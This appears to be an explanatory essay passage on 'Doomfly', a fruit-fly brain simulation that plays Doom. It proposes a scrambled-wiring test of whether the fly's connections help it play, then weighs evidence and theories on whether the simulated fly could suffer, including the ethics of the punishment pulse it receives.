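If they do change, one of Liu's results is relevant. Liu simulated learning in the mushroom body, where separate groups of dopamine neurons signal reward and punishment, and varied seven unknown properties of the neurons. Among the settings with which the model learned well, keeping the two groups' connections separate, as in the fly, gave better memory than mixing them in 88% and worse memory in none. PPL101 belongs to the punishment group, so this separation could plausibly help a *Doom* player learn, although the simulated flies were learning about smells rather than pictures.

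A *Doom* comparison would require choosing carefully which connections to scramble. Swapping connections throughout the nervous system would scatter the photoreceptors' targets, and some signals from the screen might then bypass the medulla, where the picture apparently gets lost. A scrambled brain could then play better than the fly's for the same reason that Park's rewired animals did. It would be more informative to leave the eyes, the visual system and the connections onto the output neurons intact, and scramble only the connections in between.

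Each swapped connection should also keep its synapse count and its sign, so that an inhibitory neuron stays inhibitory. The swap still changes how much input each receiving neuron gets. If a→b has 12 synapses and c→d has 3, swapping their targets reduces neuron b's input from this pair from 12 synapses to 3. The tester would therefore need to adjust the overall synapse strength separately for every network, including the fly's. Otherwise, a scrambled brain might lose only because its neurons had stopped firing.

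Against 20 scrambled brains, the fly's brain would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first by luck, as in the language study. If each of the 21 played 1,600 rounds of 50 seconds, the test would take about 19 days on one computer at normal game speed, which a hobbyist could manage. But if the picture never gets past the medulla, all 21 brains would be unable to see the game and would most likely tie, whether the fly's wiring would help or hurt a player that could see.

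## Whether a simulated fly could suffer

By the middle of September 2026, people on Reddit were arguing about whether it was moral to use a fruit fly's brain in this way, in discussions including two that Ferreira links to. Mineault mentions a user who thought the developers were torturing the virtual fly and building Roko's Basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. One developer gave the fly a virtual "fruit fly heaven" to retire to. Mineault answered the people who were worried by saying that "virtual fly brains are not conscious".

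The same question had come up in March about Eon's walking fly. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Braathen asked whether a fly that exists only in a computer deserves moral consideration, reasoning that a full copy of the brain should in theory feel pleasure and pain. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes a thread in which Andregg, Eon's chief executive, wrote, "We don't know what its experience is - nobody does," and added that the company took the possibility seriously.

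The obvious concern in Doomfly is the pulse that the program sends to the PPL101 dopamine neurons when the player takes damage. The argument for worrying about it has three premises.

1. Living fruit flies may have experiences, including unpleasant ones.
2. Whether something has experiences may depend on how its parts affect one another, and not on what they are made of.
3. The simulation may reproduce enough of the way a fly's neurons affect one another.

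If all three are true, the simulated fly may feel something. For it to suffer when the player is shot, the pulse must also be unpleasant. Mineault's denial is correct if any one of these claims is false, so he could be right even if flies feel pain and some computer programs could too.

### Do living flies feel pain?

Biologists distinguish nociception, which is detecting harm and reacting to it, from pain, the unpleasant experience that may come with it. Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness* gives the example of touching a hot stove. The spinal cord pulls the hand away before the slower signal to the brain causes pain. A fly that jumps away from heat has therefore shown nociception, but not necessarily pain.

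Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025), in *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, looked for reactions beyond reflexes. They used light to activate one class of body-sensing neurons at a time and tracked where the flies walked. Most classes only made the flies pause or groom. One class, about 30 heat-sensing neurons on the abdomen, made them run and jump at once, then stay away from the lit area for at least 30 seconds after the light went off. Headless flies kicked and groomed when the same neurons fired but never walked away, so the escape needs the brain.

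The group also found separate neural pathways for the two reactions. Activating one type of neuron that runs up to the brain made flies jump but did not keep them away afterwards. Activating another group, which connects to dopamine neurons that help to form bad memories, produced the lasting avoidance. Jones and colleagues conclude that flies meet several common criteria for pain. But lasting avoidance could also reflect a preference for somewhere cooler, because in one of their own control experiments, neurons in the antennae that detect mere warmth drove flies away even more strongly.

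In 2022, Gibbons and colleagues compared the published evidence on insects with eight criteria for pain, such as whether painkillers change an animal's responses and whether it will put up with harm for a reward. Adult flies and cockroaches each met six, which the reviewers counted as strong evidence of pain. *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* cites the review as a reason for precaution but says it is not definitive proof. Asterisk mentions that gabapentin and ibuprofen reduce insects' responses to harm, but a drug can do that by reducing activity in the nerves that detect harm, whether or not the insect feels anything.

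Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, describe behaviour that is harder to explain as reflexes. Male fruit flies without mating opportunities seek out alcohol. Flies that see dead flies die sooner. After an injury, flies can become hypersensitive to stimuli that didn't bother them before, much as people with chronic pain do. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* reports similar changes in ants. Chittka and colleagues think the probability that insects have experiences is rising, but they also warn that when animals stop trying to escape repeated, inescapable shocks, it looks like despair, yet even headless cockroaches do this.

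In 2016, Barron and Klein argued from the structure of the brain instead. As *The search for invertebrate consciousness* explains, they start from a theory that the midbrain, an ancient region beneath the cortex, is enough for basic consciousness in vertebrates. The midbrain combines information from the senses into a model of the animal moving through its surroundings. An insect's central complex does much the same, so they infer that insects are conscious too. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* rejects that theory, citing evidence that people need a cortex to have experiences. If that is right, Barron and Klein's argument fails, but insects could still have experiences that arise in some other way.

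The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of researchers launched in April 2024, describes consciousness as a "realistic possibility" in many invertebrates. *Phenomenal interface theory* quotes its list, which includes insects. "Realistic possibility" seems about right for the evidence on flies. The first premise is only that flies *may* have experiences, and it is the best supported of the three.

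### Could a computer program feel anything?

The second premise is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what it does, not what it's made of. The philosopher David Chalmers defends it with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, so the person keeps talking and acting as before. If experience faded along the way, the person would go on sincerely describing vivid colours and pains that were no longer there, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. Because the argument relies on exact replacements, it gives little support to the claim that a network could have experiences if its model neurons are all identical and respond quite differently from real ones.

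*Insect Consciousness* raises the more basic difficulty that nobody has found a task that only something with experiences could do. A robot, for example, can know its surroundings in the sense that it uses information about them to navigate. Without a task that requires experience, it is hard to know which functions a program would have to copy.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a different answer. Under this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts together constrain their past and future states more than they do separately. For a simulation, the relevant parts are the computer's circuits, and an ordinary processor has the same circuits whether it is running a fly brain or a spreadsheet. Tononi and Christof Koch have therefore argued that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on a conventional computer would experience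 next to nothing. A machine with a physical circuit for every neuron might be different. Researchers have already run a fly brain on the Loihi 2 chip, but the chip doesn't clearly meet that condition because each of its cores simulates many neurons in turn.

Supporters of biological views tie experience to being alive. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that feelings come from how the brain regulates the body and keeps it alive. Doomfly has no temperature or blood chemistry to regulate, and when its player dies, the program starts another round. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a brain on a computer doesn't by itself produce a mind, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

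| View | Doomfly on an ordinary computer | An exact emulation of a fly on the same computer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Depends on how much of the fly it reproduces | Feels whatever the living fly would |
| Integrated information theory | Almost certainly feels nothing | Almost certainly feels nothing |
| Biological views | Feels nothing | Feels nothing, unless simulated life counts as life |

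So the third premise matters only to people who think some form of functionalism has at least a fair chance of being true.

### Does the simulation reproduce enough of the fly?

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares a simulation to a weather forecast, which drifts away from the real weather after a week or so. It compares an emulation to a program that reproduces an old games console's hardware so faithfully that the games still work. The fly models, which lack electrical synapses and most of the brain's chemistry, are much more like the forecast.

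It is less clear how much this matters. One commenter on the article argued that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections, round off the numbers or add noise, and that brains are probably at least as robust. Another replied that rounding errors are mostly independent of one another, while a missing chemical signal affects the whole brain in the same direction. They gave the example of LSD, where about a microgram reaching the brain is enough to change a person's experience drastically, although the wiring diagram stays essentially the same.

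On feelings, the second reader has the stronger argument. Hunger, arousal and, in people, mood depend heavily on slow chemical signals that the simulation leaves out. When Jones and colleagues stimulated real flies, the flies kept away for half a minute. In the simulation with fixed connections, the direct effect of a pulse to PPL101 fades within about a tenth of a second. Even if the pulse set off the mushroom body's self-exciting loop, the resulting endless firing would resemble a seizure more than a bad mood.

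Barron and Klein think the central complex matters because it models the moving animal from several senses at once. In Doomfly, signals from the game's picture apparently stop in the medulla, and the simulated fly gets none from a body, so its central complex has roughly the right wiring but almost nothing to model. Even someone convinced by Barron and Klein's case for living flies therefore has a reason to doubt that this simulation feels anything.

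The third premise is therefore the weakest. Its probability is hard to estimate because nobody knows which features of the brain a fly's experiences depend on, if it has any. If wiring and spikes were enough, the simulation would be a much closer copy in the relevant respect than its failures at *Doom* suggest.

### Why a punishment neuron need not hurt

"Punishment" describes PPL101's effect on learning. In *An optogenetic analogue of second-order reinforcement in Drosophila*, König, Khalili and colleagues (2019) use the word for a signal that makes flies avoid an odour later. This usage leaves open whether the signal feels bad to the fly. Chittka and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea of insect consciousness, but they think basic learning of this kind is far from enough to show it.

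Experiments on the opposite type of neuron show that such labels can mislead. The PAM neurons release dopamine as a reward signal, and activating them while a fly smells something teaches it to approach that odour. According to *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, activating the same neurons also made flies stop eating, speed up and leave the lit area. If the activation simply caused pleasure, the flies should have stayed in the light. Claridge-Chang found that flies were strongly and immediately attracted when one large set of PAM neurons was activated, but showed some avoidance with a more restricted set, so the immediate effect seems to depend on which cells are activated and under what conditions.

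Even switching neurons off can act as a punishment. In *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences*, researchers switched off certain reward neurons while flies smelled an odour, and the flies avoided that odour afterwards. PPL101 also suppresses food-seeking memories in well-fed flies, so if its firing were pain, one would expect flies to feel pain after a good meal.

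Doomfly's version of PPL101 may not even act as a punishment signal for learning, because the pulse can't cause learning unless the program has a rule for changing synapses. The pulse also bypasses the nerves that detect harm.

Still, the name PPL101 refers to real neurons that respond to electric shocks, and their simulated counterparts connect to the same partners, as far as the map is accurate. Someone who thinks that flies feel shocks, and that the feeling comes from patterns of activity, has a reason to be more uneasy about this pulse than about a random one. That reason depends on the third premise, though, because activity in PPL101 would presumably hurt only as part of a much larger pattern.

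### How much caution is reasonable

Anders Sandberg's paper *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes that we assume an emulated brain could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. Sandberg, who now advises Eon, reasons that it is better to treat an imitation as the real thing than to mistreat something that can feel.

The rule is not very demanding for a fly. Sims and Sebo (2025) call insects the most common but least protected research animals, and scientists use billions of them a year. Researchers have shocked living flies to find out what PPL101 does. By that standard, Doomfly would be acceptable even if it felt everything a living fly feels, though one could equally conclude that the standard for living flies is too low.

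Sandberg also points out that experimenters can prevent pain in an emulation in ways they can't in an animal, for example by blocking the activity responsible. Wormuth could easily do this in Doomfly by deleting the pulse, which doesn't help the fly learn if its synapses never change.

Doomfly is not an emulation, so some later proposals fit it better. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argued in 2023 that an AI system deserves some moral consideration if it has at least a one in a thousand (0.1%) chance of being sentient. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone gives the first premise a 30% chance, the second 30% if the first is true, and the third 1% if both are. The combined chance is 0.09%, just under the threshold. If the last figure is 2% instead, the combined chance is 0.18%, and the fly would deserve some moral consideration. Nobody has a good way of choosing between 1% and 2%.

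Critics of such caution can reply that it would cover a huge number of ordinary programs. Engineers train game-playing software with negative rewards, often millions of times. The monsters in *Doom* would also be candidates, since the game's source code gives each type a "painchance", which is 200 out of 256 for an imp, so about 78% of hits make it flinch. Hardly anyone thinks the imp is in pain, and a rule that would have people worry about it is of little practical use.

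The best answer is to restrict the caution to programs that copy the brain of an animal that may itself be sentient. This excludes the imp and includes Doomfly, but it doesn't settle whether scrambled copies of the fly's brain count. A test of whether the fly's wiring helps at *Doom* would send the pulse to such copies too.

There may also be moral reasons to run fly simulations. Braathen asked whether people could increase the world's welfare by running millions of them in ideal conditions. Someone replied on the forum that a more practical benefit might be replacing some of the living flies in laboratories. If so, avoiding simulations out of caution could leave more animals to suffer.

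Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient and that stopping the experiments would be "absurd and inconsistent", given how many real flies have died for science. But the lack of respect bothers him. He asks what people who are flippant about a fly will do when the connectome comes from a cat or a human baby, and suggests practising gratitude now, in small ways. His concern applies whether or not the simulated fly feels anything, because it is about the habits of the people running it.

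### What would change people's minds

For living flies, one of the most useful findings would be that injured flies choose food containing a painkiller and uninjured flies do not. This would suggest that the injury bothers them and that they value relief. The case for doubt would be stronger if more of the supposed signs of emotion appeared in headless insects, as apparent despair already has.

Choosing between functionalism and its rivals depends mainly on research with people, who can report what they experience. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a test of integrated information theory against global workspace theory, a functionalist theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The results from 256 people contradicted some of each theory's predictions. Further tests could make it more or less plausible that a program can feel, but nothing the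 *Doom* fly does could persuade someone who thinks only living things have experiences.

For people who are open to functionalism, the simulation itself is worth testing. The male map includes the nerve cord, so a developer could stimulate the abdominal heat sensors and see whether the signal reaches the escape neurons and PPL101. The developer could then check whether the stimulus causes a change that outlasts it, and whether the simulated fly would accept the stimulus in return for enough simulated sugar. If these effects appeared without anyone programming or training them in, Mineault's flat denial would be harder to defend. Backing away after being shot would not be good evidence, because a single line in the output mapping can produce that behavior.
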